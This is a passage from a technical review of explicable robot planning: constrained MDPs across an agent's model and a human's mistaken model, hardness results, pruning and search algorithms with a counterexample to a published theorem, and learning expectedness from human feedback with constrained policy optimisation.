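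$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r_H(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mathbf{1}[s=s_0] + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\, T(s \mid s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r_A(s,a) \ge \delta\, V_A^*(s_0)$$

The first constraint makes the frequencies consistent with the dynamics, and the second is the value bound. The resulting policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so this method is still practical for large tasks.

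In the handover with $\delta = 0.8$, the program returns the random mix of the detour and near placement that exactly meets the floor of 80.

A problem of this form is a constrained MDP, and Hanni and colleagues point out that safe explicable planning becomes one when the dynamics and discount factors match. The program above solves an easier version of their problem because it enforces the bound only from the starting state and may return a randomized policy. Enforcing the bound from every state would require a separate set of frequencies for each starting state, all produced by the same policy. If the two models had different dynamics, each model would likewise need its own set of frequencies, produced by the same policy.

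### One policy with two sets of frequencies

Suppose a robot in room $s_1$ can leave by exit $a$ or exit $b$. One exit ends the task, and the other leads to room $s_2$, where the robot chooses between $a$ and $b$ again before the task ends. In the agent's model, exit $a$ leads to $s_2$. The human mistakenly believes that $b$ does. The policy $(a,b)$ takes $a$ in the first room and $b$ in the second.

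The policy $(a,a)$ visits the second room once in the agent's model and never in the human's. It therefore has two sets of occupancy frequencies, $x_A$ and $x_H$. The value bound depends on $x_A$ and the human's value on $x_H$, so the program needs both sets as unknowns. It also has to ensure that they come from the same policy:

$$x_A(s,a) \sum_{a'} x_H(s,a') = x_H(s,a) \sum_{a'} x_A(s,a')$$

This equation multiplies unknowns together, so the program is no longer linear. Without the equation, the program would combine the human's best policy with the agent's best policy, and the agent can't follow both. The same problem occurs if only the discount factors differ, because the frequencies depend on them too.

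The linear program also relied on a property of random policies that can fail with two models. In a single model, choosing between policies at random at the start gives the same frequencies as some policy without memory. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the start, then follows $(a,a)$ on heads and $(b,b)$ on tails. It reaches the second room only on heads in the agent's model, and only on tails in the human's. No policy without memory can match these frequencies in both models, because it would have to take $a$ every time in the second room and also take $b$ every time.

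### How hard the problem is

Some of the difficulty would remain even with a better formulation. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studies how to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost across two models that have the same costs but different dynamics. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

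The proof for deterministic policies uses the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For each number, the agent chooses between two actions. The first costs that number in one model and nothing in the other, and the second does the reverse, so the total costs in the two models add up to the sum of the list. Suppose a floor limits the cost in the agent's model to half the sum. A policy can then also keep the cost in the human's model to half the sum exactly when an equal split exists.

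The same construction works when the two models share dynamics and differ only in rewards, so requiring a deterministic policy is enough to make the problem hard. The linear program avoids this hardness by randomising, since taking each action half the time gives equal costs. Randomising does not avoid it when the dynamics differ. Li proves that finding the best random policy without memory of earlier states is also NP-hard for two models. These are worst-case results, and the splitting problem is easy when the numbers are small.

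Li also constructs a two-model task in which one policy is better than every policy close to it but worse than another policy farther away. An algorithm that improves a policy by small steps can therefore get stuck at the worse one.

Memory can also help. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018) gives the example of a treatment that must work for two groups of patients whom doctors can't tell apart. A patient's responses so far are evidence of which group the patient is in, so a good policy uses them. In some two-model tasks, a policy with unlimited memory has a higher chance of success in both models than any policy with finite memory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that the best policy for the worse of two models may have to keep changing over time.

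But when one of the models contains a human's mistakes, a policy with memory can take advantage of them. In the cliff world, the human believes that the robot may drift sideways, which never happens in the agent's model. A policy with memory could follow the edge until the first sideways drift and then stay as far away as she expects. That would raise its value in her model without lowering its value in the agent's, but the real robot would never drift, so it would follow the edge all the way. Hanni and colleagues rule this out by considering only policies without memory. Such a policy can still gain value in her model from its choices in states that the real robot never reaches, but the bound limits those choices too.

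Some of the strongest hardness results apply only when the number of models is not fixed. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) studies policies that must reach a target with probability 1 in every model. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards over a fixed number of steps. The table compares their results with those for two models. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

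| What one policy must do | Two models | Number of models not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with certainty in every model | Raskin and Sankur: polynomial time | Van der Vegt and colleagues: PSPACE-complete |
| Reach a target with at least a set probability in each model | Raskin and Sankur: NP-hard, even without cycles | At least as hard as for two |
| Maximise the worst-case reward, using only the current state and time | Li: NP-hard | Bovy and colleagues: $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete |

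With full memory, the last problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of models is not fixed. A policy that must reach a target with certainty may also need memory that grows exponentially with the number of models. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (Brown, 2022) shows that finding one policy for many MDPs is NP-hard even for tasks of three steps, but neither hardness result carries over to two models. The easy case in the table is a guarantee of certainty, which has limited use for a value bound because the bound concerns averages.

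### Removing actions that break the bound

Before it searches, the agent can discard some actions. Let $Q_A^*(s,a)$ be the value in the agent's model of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Hanni and colleagues keep an action only if

$$Q_A^*(s,a) \ge \delta\, V_A^*(s)$$

This never removes a policy that satisfies the bound. If a policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, it can't earn more from there than $Q_A^*(s,a)$, because following $\pi$ afterwards is at best as good as acting optimally:

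$$V_A^\pi(s) = r_A(s,a) + \gamma_A \sum_{s'} T_A(s' \mid s,a)\, V_A^\pi(s') \le Q_A^*(s,a)$$

If $Q_A^*(s,a)$ is below the floor for $s$, then $V_A^\pi(s)$ is too, and the policy breaks the bound.

A policy can break the bound even if each of its paths passes the test, because small losses can add up. In the earlier robot example with points A and B, each familiar path passes by itself, but a policy that takes both breaks the bound. So the agent still has to check whole policies after pruning.

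The idea comes from Wray and colleagues, who prune more strictly, so that every combination of the remaining actions stays within the limit. If the policy may lose at most $d$ in total, each action may lose at most $(1-\gamma)d$. Even if the agent loses that much at every step, the discounted total is

$$(1-\gamma)d\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = d$$

Hanni and colleagues restate this rule for a share of the best value, with $1-(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$ in place of $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the threshold is 0.995, so an action may give up only 0.5% of the best value, compared with 10% under their own rule.

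The stricter threshold excludes many policies that satisfy the bound. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.85$, the threshold would be 0.9925, which rules out the detour in the handover because choosing it gives up 12% of the value in a single step. Wray and colleagues' rule covers the case where the agent gives up value at every step, but the robot does so only once.

Restating the rule as a share also weakens its guarantee. Suppose a robot is 40 steps from its only reward, and each step loses 0.5% of the best value from its current state. That value grows just enough to cancel the discounting as the robot gets closer, so each step loses 0.5% of the best value at the start, and the total loss is 20%. The policy therefore breaks a bound of 0.9, even though every action passes the 0.995 test. The original rule, with a fixed allowance, does not have this problem.

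### Searching down from the agent's best policy

Hanni and colleagues find the full Pareto set with an algorithm called policy descent tree search. It starts with the agent's best policy, which always satisfies the bound, and gradually makes it worse in the agent's model:

1. Take a policy that satisfies the bound, and change its action in one state to one that is no better in the agent's model.
2. If the new policy satisfies the bound in every state, keep it for further changes. Otherwise, discard it and do not change it further.
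3. Compare each policy that satisfies the bound with the others in the human's model, and remove any that another policy dominates.

The second step is safe because a change of this kind can't raise the policy's value in any state. Taking a worse action once lowers the value or leaves it the same, and repeating it on later visits can't raise it. So once a policy's value falls below the floor in some state, further changes of the same kind can't raise it back to the floor.

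The search must also be able to reach every policy that satisfies the bound. If such a policy $\pi$ differs from the agent's best policy $\pi_A$, there is at least one state where changing its action back to that of $\pi_A$ leaves the policy no worse. If every such change made $\pi$ worse, making all of them together would too, but that would produce $\pi_A$, the best policy.

After that change, the new policy is at least as good as $\pi$ in every state of the agent's model, so it also satisfies the bound. It differs from $\pi_A$ in one fewer state than $\pi$ does. Repeating such changes eventually produces $\pi_A$, and reversing them gives a path from $\pi_A$ to $\pi$ on which every policy satisfies the bound. The search can still follow this path after pruning, because pruning removes no action used by the policies on the path.

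Hanni and colleagues also considered starting with the human's best policy and improving it in the agent's model until it satisfied the bound. They rejected this simpler search because it can miss policies in the Pareto set.

The proof applies to every policy that satisfies the bound, not only the Pareto-optimal ones. The search therefore evaluates all of them, and it is not guided by the human's model. Its running time depends mainly on how many policies the bound allows, which can grow exponentially with the number of states.

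### The greedy search and a counterexample

When one policy is enough, Hanni and colleagues use a faster method called policy ascent greedy search. It also starts with the agent's best policy, then tries to raise that policy's value in the human's model. For each state and action, it switches to that action if doing so would be at least as good in the human's model and the changed policy would still satisfy the bound. It stops when a full pass over the states and actions changes nothing.

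If followed literally, the published pseudocode for both searches never stops, because a policy's current action always passes the test when compared with itself. A working version must skip changes that leave the policy the same, and the tree search must also keep a record of the policies it has already visited.

Hanni and colleagues state as a theorem that the greedy search returns a policy in the Pareto set. The two-room task provides a counterexample, which does not come from their paper. Let $\delta = 0.9$, with no discounting and these rewards:

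- In the agent's model, exit $a$ from $s_1$ costs 50 and leads to $s_2$, while exit $b$ ends the task with a reward of 46. In $s_2$, $a$ earns 100 and $b$ earns 91.
- In the human's model, exit $a$ from $s_1$ ends the task with a reward of 5, while exit $b$ leads to $s_2$ at no cost. In $s_2$, $a$ earns 0 and $b$ earns 10.

The best values in the agent's model are $-50 + 100 = 50$ from $s_1$ and 100 from $s_2$, so the floors are 45 and 90. Pruning removes nothing, since $b$ has a value of 46 in the first room and 91 in the second.

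| Policy | Agent's values from $s_1$, $s_2$ | Satisfies the bound | Human's values from $s_1$, $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,a)$ | 50, 100 | Yes | 5, 0 |
| $(a,b)$ | 41, 91 | No | 5, 10 |
| $(b,a)$ | 46, 100 | Yes | 0, 0 |
| $(b,b)$ | 46, 91 | Yes | 10, 10 |

The greedy search starts at $(a,a)$. Switching to $b$ in the first room would lower the human's value there from 5 to 0, so the search rejects it. Switching to $b$ in the second room would raise her value there from 0 to 10, but the resulting policy, $(a,b)$, is worth only 41 from $s_1$ in the agent's model and breaks the bound. The search therefore stops at $(a,a)$, although $(b,b)$ satisfies the bound and is better for the human from both rooms. The same thing happens with a discount factor of 0.99 in both models.

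The full proof in the appendix to Hanni and colleagues' paper has a gap at this point. The proof correctly shows that if the search stops at a policy outside the Pareto set, some other policy that satisfies the bound must dominate it, and that switching to one of the dominating policy's actions would be an improvement in the human's model. But the proof checks the bound for the dominating policy, while the algorithm checks it for the current policy with only one action changed. In the two-room task, $(b,b)$ satisfies the bound but $(a,b)$ does not.

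The exact search finds $(b,b)$ by switching to $b$ in the first room, which lowers the agent's value from 50 to 46, and then switching to $b$ in the second. The greedy search never makes the first switch because the resulting policy, $(b,a)$, is worse for the human than the starting policy.

The greedy search always returns a policy that satisfies the bound and is, in the human's model, at least as good from every state as the agent's best policy. But it may miss improvements that require changing several actions together.

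An agent that needs one policy from the Pareto set can instead use an integer program. Let $y(s,a)$ be 1 if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it doesn't, with exactly one action per state. For each of the two models, the program requires for every state and action that

$$V(s) \le r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') + K\,(1 - y(s,a))$$

The number $K$ is large enough that the constraint has no effect for actions the policy doesn't take. The program also requires $V_A(s) \ge \delta V_A^*(s)$ in every state, and maximises the sum of $V_H(s)$ over all states. Any policy that dominated the solution would have a larger sum, so the solution must be in the Pareto set. In the two-room task, the solution is $(b,b)$.

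Solving such a program can still take exponential time, but general-purpose solvers are often much faster. Hanni and colleagues compared their searches only with brute force. Bovy and colleagues cite earlier branch-and-bound and decomposition methods for planning with several models, so a stronger comparison may have been possible.

### Grouping states in larger tasks

Even after pruning, both searches can have an exponential number of policies to consider. Hanni and colleagues therefore group similar states and make the policy take the same action throughout each group. In their larger cliff world, they sorted the 301 states in which the robot can act into 10 groups by features such as distance from the cliff. This reduces the number of policies from $4^{301}$ to $4^{10}$, or about a million. In another task, the wumpus world, they sorted 2,116 states into 15 groups.

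The searches keep their guarantees only if the states in each group should share an action. If the best action is left in one cell of a group and right in another, the best policy is not among the candidates. The exact search can also miss some of the remaining policies, because it discards a branch when a policy breaks the bound. Changing the action of a whole group may raise the agent's value in some states and lower it in others, so the discarded policy may have descendants that satisfy the bound.

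Hanni and colleagues chose the groups by hand and did not measure how much the grouping reduced value. They could not have compared the results with the true Pareto set, since the ungrouped tasks are far too large for the exact search. For continuous tasks, where no planner can list the states, later methods learn a policy instead.

### Results in the cliff and wumpus worlds

The small cliff world is a grid of 4 by 5 cells, and the large one is 4 by 100. In the agent's model, a move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. In the human's model, a move succeeds only 70% of the time. The robot has a 10% chance each of drifting left of its intended direction, drifting right of it, or staying put. The human expects the robot to keep away from the edge because of this risk of drifting as well as the rough ground. The penalty for falling is 100 in the small world and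 1,000 in the large one, and the reward for reaching the goal is the same size.

In the wumpus world, a robot has to leave a cave of 5 by 5 cells while avoiding the wumpus, a monster that always moves towards it. The reward is 100 for leaving, 30 for each of two gold coins, and −100 for meeting the wumpus. The robot's moves always succeed in the agent's model, but in the human's model they can go wrong in the same way as in the cliff worlds, so passing close to the wumpus looks dangerous to the human.

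The table gives the number of policies that each search evaluated and its running time in minutes on a dual-core laptop. The searches in the large cliff world and the wumpus world used grouped states.

| World | $\delta$ | Exact, no pruning | Exact, with pruning | Policies in the Pareto set | Greedy, with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cliff | 0.95 | 8,448 (4.8 min) | 2,816 (1.7 min) | 1 | 10 (0.01 min) |
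| Small cliff | 0.90 | 169,000 (102.2 min) | 149,000 (90.3 min) | 3 | 19 (0.01 min) |
| Small cliff | 0.85 | 313,000 (184.4 min) | 274,000 (164.2 min) | 3 | 19 (0.01 min) |
| Large cliff | 0.97 | 684 (7.9 min) | 620 (7.1 min) | 1 | 32 (0.4 min) |
| Large cliff | 0.95 | 1,846 (21.0 min) | 1,677 (18.2 min) | 3 | 30 (0.4 min) |
| Large cliff | 0.90 | 2,268 (25.4 min) | 2,060 (25.0 min) | 2 | 27 (0.4 min) |
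| Wumpus | 0.95 | 61 (0.9 min) | 13 (0.3 min) | 1 | 5 (0.1 min) |
| Wumpus | 0.93 | 1,489 (21.7 min) | 179 (4.1 min) | 25 | 5 (0.2 min) |
| Wumpus | 0.90 | 24,000 (359.1 min) | 729 (42.1 min) | 197 | 5 (0.2 min) |

Pruning helped most in the wumpus world. At $\delta = 0.90$, it removed 97% of the policies and reduced the running time from about six hours to 42 minutes. In the small cliff world, at the same $\delta$, it removed only about 12%. Few single moves there lower the value by as much as a tenth of the best value, so most actions passed the test.

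The exact search slows sharply as the bound loosens. In the small cliff world, lowering $\delta$ from 0.95 to 0.90 made it evaluate about 50 times as many policies, even with pruning. The greedy search took less than half a minute in every case in the table.

In the large cliff world at $\delta = 0.95$, the robot moved away from the edge but not as far as the human expected. The Pareto set for this world had three policies at $\delta = 0.95$ and two at the looser bound of $\delta = 0.90$. Loosening the bound can shrink the set because it may admit a policy that dominates several of the earlier ones.

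In the small cliff world at $\delta = 0.90$, the three Pareto-optimal policies were worth about 37, 29 and 14 in the human's model from the robot's starting cell. The policy worth 14 was in the set only because it did better from some other cells. The greedy search returned the policy worth 29, which was not the best choice for a robot that always starts in that cell. Hanni and colleagues picked the policy worth 37 from the exact search's results because it needed fewer turns.

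In the wumpus world, the robot's best policy collected both coins while staying close to the wumpus. The human expected the robot to keep its distance and take only one coin. At $\delta = 0.90$, the exact search returned 197 policies, and Hanni and colleagues chose the one that kept the greatest average distance from the wumpus. Under that policy, the robot took a longer route but still collected both coins. With the greedy search, the robot also kept its distance for most of the way.

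### The table-setting robot

In the physical experiment, Hanni and colleagues ran the napkin-and-vase task on a Kinova MOVO, a two-armed wheeled robot. In the agent's model, reaching past the vase to the user's plate always tips the vase over. The robot can move the vase first, which works 90% of the time but carries a small risk of tipping it over. The reward is the same wherever the robot puts the napkin on the user's table.

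In the human's model, the vase is not an obstacle, and the robot earns 10 for placing the napkin beside the plate and nothing for placing it anywhere else. The user therefore expects the robot to pick up the napkin and put it straight down beside her plate.

The agent's best plan also has two steps, but leaves the napkin beside the vase, away from the user. Under the bounds, the robot instead drove round to the user's side ($\delta = 0.85$) or moved the vase first ($\delta = 0.80$). It never reached past the vase, because that plan is certain to tip the vase over, which puts its value far below either bound.

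The greedy search produced both plans. In the human's model, each takes three actions and ends with the napkin beside the plate, so the two appear equally good. The search accepts changes that leave the human's value the same, so the robot may have moved the vase at $\delta = 0.80$ because of a tie rather than because the user would have expected it more. In the agent's model, moving the vase risks spilling the water, while driving round avoids that risk. A rule that broke ties in favour of the agent's value would have kept the safer plan at both settings.

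The researchers wrote the human's model themselves in all of these experiments and report no user study. The results show that the searches can find compromises between two given models, but not whether real people would find the robot's behaviour less surprising.

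## What if the human's model must be learned from feedback?

The searches in the previous section need the human's model as an input, but few people could write down the transition probabilities they believe in. They can more easily watch two short clips of a robot and pick the one closer to what they expected. Gong and Zhang's explicable policy search learns from these choices. It also works when states and actions are continuous and so cannot be listed.

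### A reward for being expected

A trajectory $\tau$ is a complete sequence of states and actions. Its probability depends on the starting state, the dynamics and the policy:

$$p_A(\tau) = \rho(s_0) \prod_t T_A(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The human's expectations give the same trajectory another probability, $p_H(\tau)$, with her dynamics $T_H$ and the policy $\pi_H$ that she expects in place of $T_A$ and $\pi$. The explicability score is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

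$$-D_{KL}(p_A \,\|\, p_H) = -\mathbb{E}_{p_A}\left[\sum_t \log T_A + \log \pi - \log T_H - \log \pi_H\right]$$

The score falls when the agent often produces trajectories that she thinks are rare.

The agent doesn't know $T_H$ or $\pi_H$, but the score contains only the sum of their logarithms. Gong and Zhang therefore learn that sum directly, as a *surrogate reward*:

$$u_H(s_t,a_t) = \log T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \log \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)$$

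They show people pairs of clips, ask which is more expected, and fit $u_H$ to the answers. The fit assumes that a person chooses clip 1 over clip 2 with probability

$$\frac{e^{U_1}}{e^{U_1} + e^{U_2}}$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the clips' total surrogate rewards. With totals of −1 and −2, for example, she would pick the first clip 73% of the time. To save questions, the agent asks about the pairs whose answers it is least sure of.

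This reward combines her beliefs about the dynamics with her beliefs about the agent's aims. Suppose she gives an action a 50% chance and its outcome a 20% chance. The step then has a probability of 0.1 and a surrogate reward of $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. Another step gets the same reward if she gives the action a 10% chance and is certain of the outcome, so we can't tell from her answers whether the agent's choice or its result surprised her. The expected policy $\pi_H$ also depends on both the reward and the dynamics in her model. The surrogate is therefore enough to predict which behaviour will look normal to her, but not to infer what she wants.

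Gong and Zhang prove that a unique $u_H$ reproduces the human's expected trajectories, but two problems weaken this result in practice. The sum depends on the next state, which isn't an input to $u_H$, so the match is generally only approximate when outcomes are random. Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't identify a constant added to the reward at every step, so Gong and Zhang simply normalise the learned reward.

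The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r_A + \lambda\,(u_H + \mathcal{H}_{T_A} + \mathcal{H}_\pi)\Big)\right]$$

The entropies $\mathcal{H}_{T_A}$ and $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ measure the randomness of the next state and of the agent's choice, respectively. The first offsets a penalty for random outcomes in $u_H$. For example, if the human correctly believes that a move succeeds half the time, either outcome adds $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ to $u_H$, and the entropy adds 0.69 back. Gong and Zhang interpret $\mathcal{H}_{T_A}$ as an incentive to visit places where outcomes are random, but with an exact surrogate, the agent gains nothing from randomness and loses only where the human's probabilities are wrong.

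### Results with simulated and real people

Gong and Zhang first used simulated humans in four navigation tasks, with a reward of 100 at the goal. In two tasks, the human overestimated the danger of falling into a pit. In the other two, the human thought the robot would slip on ice but drive easily over sand, when it handled ice well and sand badly. The table gives average returns in the agent's model.

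| Task | Explicable policy search | Agent's reward only | Human feedback only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, first layout | 95.5 | 97.5 | 74.5 | 93.9 |
| Pit, second layout | 94.1 | 95.7 | 23.3 | 95.6 |
| Ice, and sand that traps the robot | 96.8 | 94.5 | −50.8 | −178.8 |
| Ice, and sand that slows the robot | 92.4 | 93.3 | 26.5 | 90.1 |

Policy shaping learns one policy from the task reward and another from the feedback, then multiplies their action probabilities. When the two policies disagree completely, the product may favour neither action, and the robot using this method got stuck on the sand. With explicable policy search, the robot went around the pit, stayed on the ice when the sand would trap it, and crossed the sand when doing so was only slower.

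The method also had the highest reported explicability in every task, but most of the scores are above 90, and a negative divergence can't exceed zero. The scores closely follow the returns, so they may include the return. If so, subtracting it gives −0.2 to −2.1 for explicable policy search and −2.5 to −4.9 for the agent that ignored the human. Explicable policy search would still score higher than that agent, but in both sand tasks it would score lower than the agent trained only on feedback.

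The human study used a driving simulator in which the car ahead slows abruptly on a sleety road. Fourteen people gave valid answers in the training phase. They rated the importance of speed, distance to the car ahead, relative speed and staying in lane, and their ratings became the weights of the agent's reward. Twelve of the 14 wrongly expected the brakes to work well on sleet. The participants then compared pairs of clips.

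The agent trained only on the task reward changed lanes at once, and the one trained only on feedback braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the car ahead. With explicable policy search, the car braked and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants rated the three behaviours from 1 to 10. Explicable policy search averaged 7.6, the feedback agent 5.9 and the task-reward agent 5.0. The overall difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.037$), but Gong and Zhang report no pairwise tests, so the study doesn't establish that their method was rated higher than the feedback agent.

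The low rating for the immediate lane change adds only weak support to the paper's claim that people overestimated the brakes. The raters were not the people whose importance ratings had favoured the manoeuvre, and a sudden lane change on sleet may alarm even someone who understands the road well. The method also assumes that the human's beliefs stay fixed while she watches, although seeing a few skids might correct them.

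### Separate limits for the task and for safety

Explicable policy search still adds its two objectives with a weight, so nothing guarantees that the agent completes its task. Hanni and colleagues replace the weight with limits in their 2025 method, safe explicable policy search. The agent solves

$$\max_\pi J_u(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_r(\pi) \ge d_0, \quad J_i(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for each safety cost } i$$

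Here $J_u$, $J_r$ and $J_i$ are the expected discounted totals of the surrogate reward, the task reward and safety cost $i$.

Their example is a self-driving car joining a motorway. The car saves energy by waiting for a large gap, but the passenger expects it to merge as fast as it can. Requiring a minimum distance from other cars would prevent a collision, but the car could still brake and accelerate hard to squeeze into a small gap. This would waste energy, so the limit on task reward rules it out, and the car instead adjusts its speed gently until a larger gap opens.

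In the handover, suppose a spill earns 0 instead of −500, and a separate safety cost of 1 applies whenever the cup tips. Near placement then has a task value of 90 and a safety cost of 0.1, so it satisfies $d_0 = 85$ but exceeds a safety limit of 0.01. The detour has a task value of 88 and no safety cost, so it satisfies both limits. With separate limits, the 12 points that the robot loses by driving round no longer reduce the risk it may take.

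A fixed $d_0$ also works when the best value is negative. But these limits hold only on average from the start of the task, while the bound in safe explicable planning holds from every state. A randomized policy could place the box near the cup in one delivery out of ten and still meet the safety limit of 0.01.

### Expectedness under the true dynamics

Safe explicable planning scores a policy by its value in the human's model, under that model's dynamics. The new method instead sums the surrogate reward under the true dynamics. The same occupancy frequencies then determine all the totals, so the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP and no longer requires a search across two models.

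The objective has changed too. In the handover, suppose she gives near placement a 90% chance and each alternative 5%, and believes that the cup tips once in 1,000 attempts. Treating each plan as a single choice gives these scores:

| Plan | Under her dynamics | Cup really tips 1 time in 10 | Cup really tips 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near placement | −0.11 | −0.80 | −3.56 |
| Far placement or detour | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

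Under the true dynamics, spills lower the robot's score because they would surprise her. If she thought a spill impossible, an exact surrogate would give it a score of minus infinity. A learned surrogate's score stays finite, so near placement still has by far the highest score in the table, even with a one-in-ten risk of a spill. Evaluating expectedness under the true dynamics therefore doesn't replace the safety limit.

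Hanni and colleagues also drop the two entropies, which would need weights of their own. Without them, the agent pursues the single most expected course of events instead of matching the whole range the human expects. It receives the 0.69 penalty for a move with two equally likely outcomes even if she knows the odds, so it may avoid harmless randomness that wouldn't have surprised her.

### How the constrained update works

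The policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. Hanni and colleagues adapt constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an existing learning algorithm for constrained MDPs. The agent runs its current policy and estimates three gradients, which show how a small change $x$ in the parameters would affect the surrogate reward ($g$), the task reward ($b_r$) and the safety cost ($b_c$). It then solves a local version of the problem:

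$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_r + b_r^\top x \ge d_0, \quad J_c + b_c^\top x \le d_1, \quad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \eta$$

The matrix $H$ measures how strongly each parameter change alters the agent's choices. The last constraint, the *trust region*, keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the gradients are reliable only nearby. If the current policy meets both limits, the update is

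$$x = \frac{1}{\kappa} H^{-1}\left(g + \nu_r b_r - \nu_c b_c\right)$$

The number $\kappa$ scales the step to fit the trust region. Each $\nu$ is positive if its limit restricts the step and zero otherwise.

Suppose the policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix and the step has a length of at most 1. The surrogate gradient is $g = (1, 0)$, the cost gradient is $b_c = (0.8, -0.6)$, and the cost is 2.1 with a limit of 2.5. The policy is well within the task limit. A full step along $g$ would raise the surrogate reward by 1 but also raise the cost to 2.9. The constrained step is about $(0.87, 0.49)$, which raises the surrogate reward by 0.87 and the cost to exactly 2.5.

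These are estimates, so a step may still overshoot. If the cost has reached 3.0, the agent ignores the surrogate reward for the moment and reduces the violation as fast as the trust region allows:

$$x = -\frac{1}{\phi} H^{-1} b_c$$

Here $\phi$ again scales the step. In the example, $x = (-0.8, 0.6)$, so the predicted cost falls to 2.0 and the surrogate reward falls by 0.8. If the policy violates several limits, the agent computes a recovery step for each and combines them, though the steps may partly cancel if raising the task reward also raises the cost.

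The published recovery formula has a minus sign for both limits. The sign for the task limit has to be positive, as it is in the ordinary update, because a minus sign lowers a task reward that is already too low.

Hanni and colleagues describe CPO as having an explicit solution for only one constraint, so they derived a solution for two constraints. A general-purpose solver could not finish within a reasonable time.

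### Two simulations and a robot arm

Hanni and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks and averaged the results over eight runs. Hanni and colleagues' preprint reports three runs.

In PointGoal, the agent must reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The user doesn't know about the hazards but thinks some boxes along the way are fragile. An agent trained only on the task reward took the shortest path and pushed a box aside. Agents trained on the surrogate reward alone, or on a weighted sum with $\lambda = 2$, avoided the boxes but entered the hazards. An agent trained with safe explicable policy search avoided both the boxes and the hazards.

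None of those baselines had a safety limit, so their violations are unsurprising. The new method also reportedly beat them on both task reward and surrogate reward, which is more surprising. An agent with limits can't outscore the best possible agent without them, so the baselines trained on a single reward can't have reached their optimum. They used a different learning algorithm, which may explain some of the difference.

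PointButton is a better test of the task limit. The agent must reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, and it loses reward when it moves away from the goal. The user expects it to press two buttons on the way. Hanni and colleagues set $d_0 = 0$ and $d_1 = 2.5$, and trained every agent with CPO and the safety limit. The agent pressed both buttons and earned a low task reward without the task limit, but pressed only the nearer button when the limit was added. An agent trained on a weighted sum with $\lambda = 3$ and no task limit also pressed one button, but it wandered and earned less task reward.

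In the physical experiment, a UR5 robot arm passed cups to a user who was setting a table. The task allowed the robot to put the cups anywhere on the table, but the user expected them near him, and a glass stood in the way. The task-reward policy left the cup beside the glass. The policy based only on expectations tipped the glass over (the researchers had replaced it with an empty plastic bottle). The weighted-sum policy lifted the glass out of the way before delivering the cup, while safe explicable policy search pushed it gently aside, which took fewer movements. The paper gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the push was.

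In all three tests, Hanni and colleagues assumed the surrogate reward instead of learning it from people, and they left a human study to future work. The results therefore show that the agent can pursue a given surrogate within limits, but not whether real feedback would produce a good enough surrogate.

Hanni and colleagues also note that the solution becomes more complicated with each added constraint. Sometimes no policy can meet all the limits, and it is unclear how far the designer should then relax $d_0$. Because the safety limits hold only on average, they suggest *shielding*, which blocks unsafe actions as they come up.

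### Feedback from people with false beliefs

An error in the learned surrogate can't loosen these limits, because the agent calculates them from its own rewards and costs. The error can only make the agent behave unexpectedly within those limits. The consequences are worse when the agent treats feedback as evidence of what the person wants. In the two-switch example, the supervisor would praise the agent for pressing left, and an agent that assumed she knew where the left switch led would conclude that she wanted the unsafe state.

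*What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) describes a method that Gong and Zhang published in 2020 to separate the two influences. People rate an agent's behaviour, and the agent uses the ratings to infer both their reward and their beliefs about its dynamics. The method assumes that a person's rating is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of the observed actions under the policy that person expects.

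In a simulated 7 by 7 grid with one good and one bad corner, the human believed either that "up" and "down" were reversed or that all four directions were rotated. Methods that assumed her beliefs were correct learned roughly the opposite of her preferences. Their reward errors were 23 to 28, compared with about 12 for joint inference, which also inferred beliefs close to her actual ones.

Gong also reports a study with a coffee-delivery robot that could carry an umbrella in the rain at the risk of spilling the coffee. Twelve people rated a humanoid robot and 12 others rated a wheeled one. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but people thought it was more likely to spill (3.6 against 2.9 on a five-point scale), and they cared more about it getting wet (3.7 against 2.8). Joint inference recovered both differences from the ratings. A version that assumed people's beliefs were correct got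 the difference in preference backwards.

Even so, more than one combination of reward and beliefs can fit the same ratings. The method relies on prior assumptions about which rewards and beliefs are plausible, and on knowing how people turn them into expectations. Different assumptions could lead to a different answer.

### Feedback on behaviour that people misjudge

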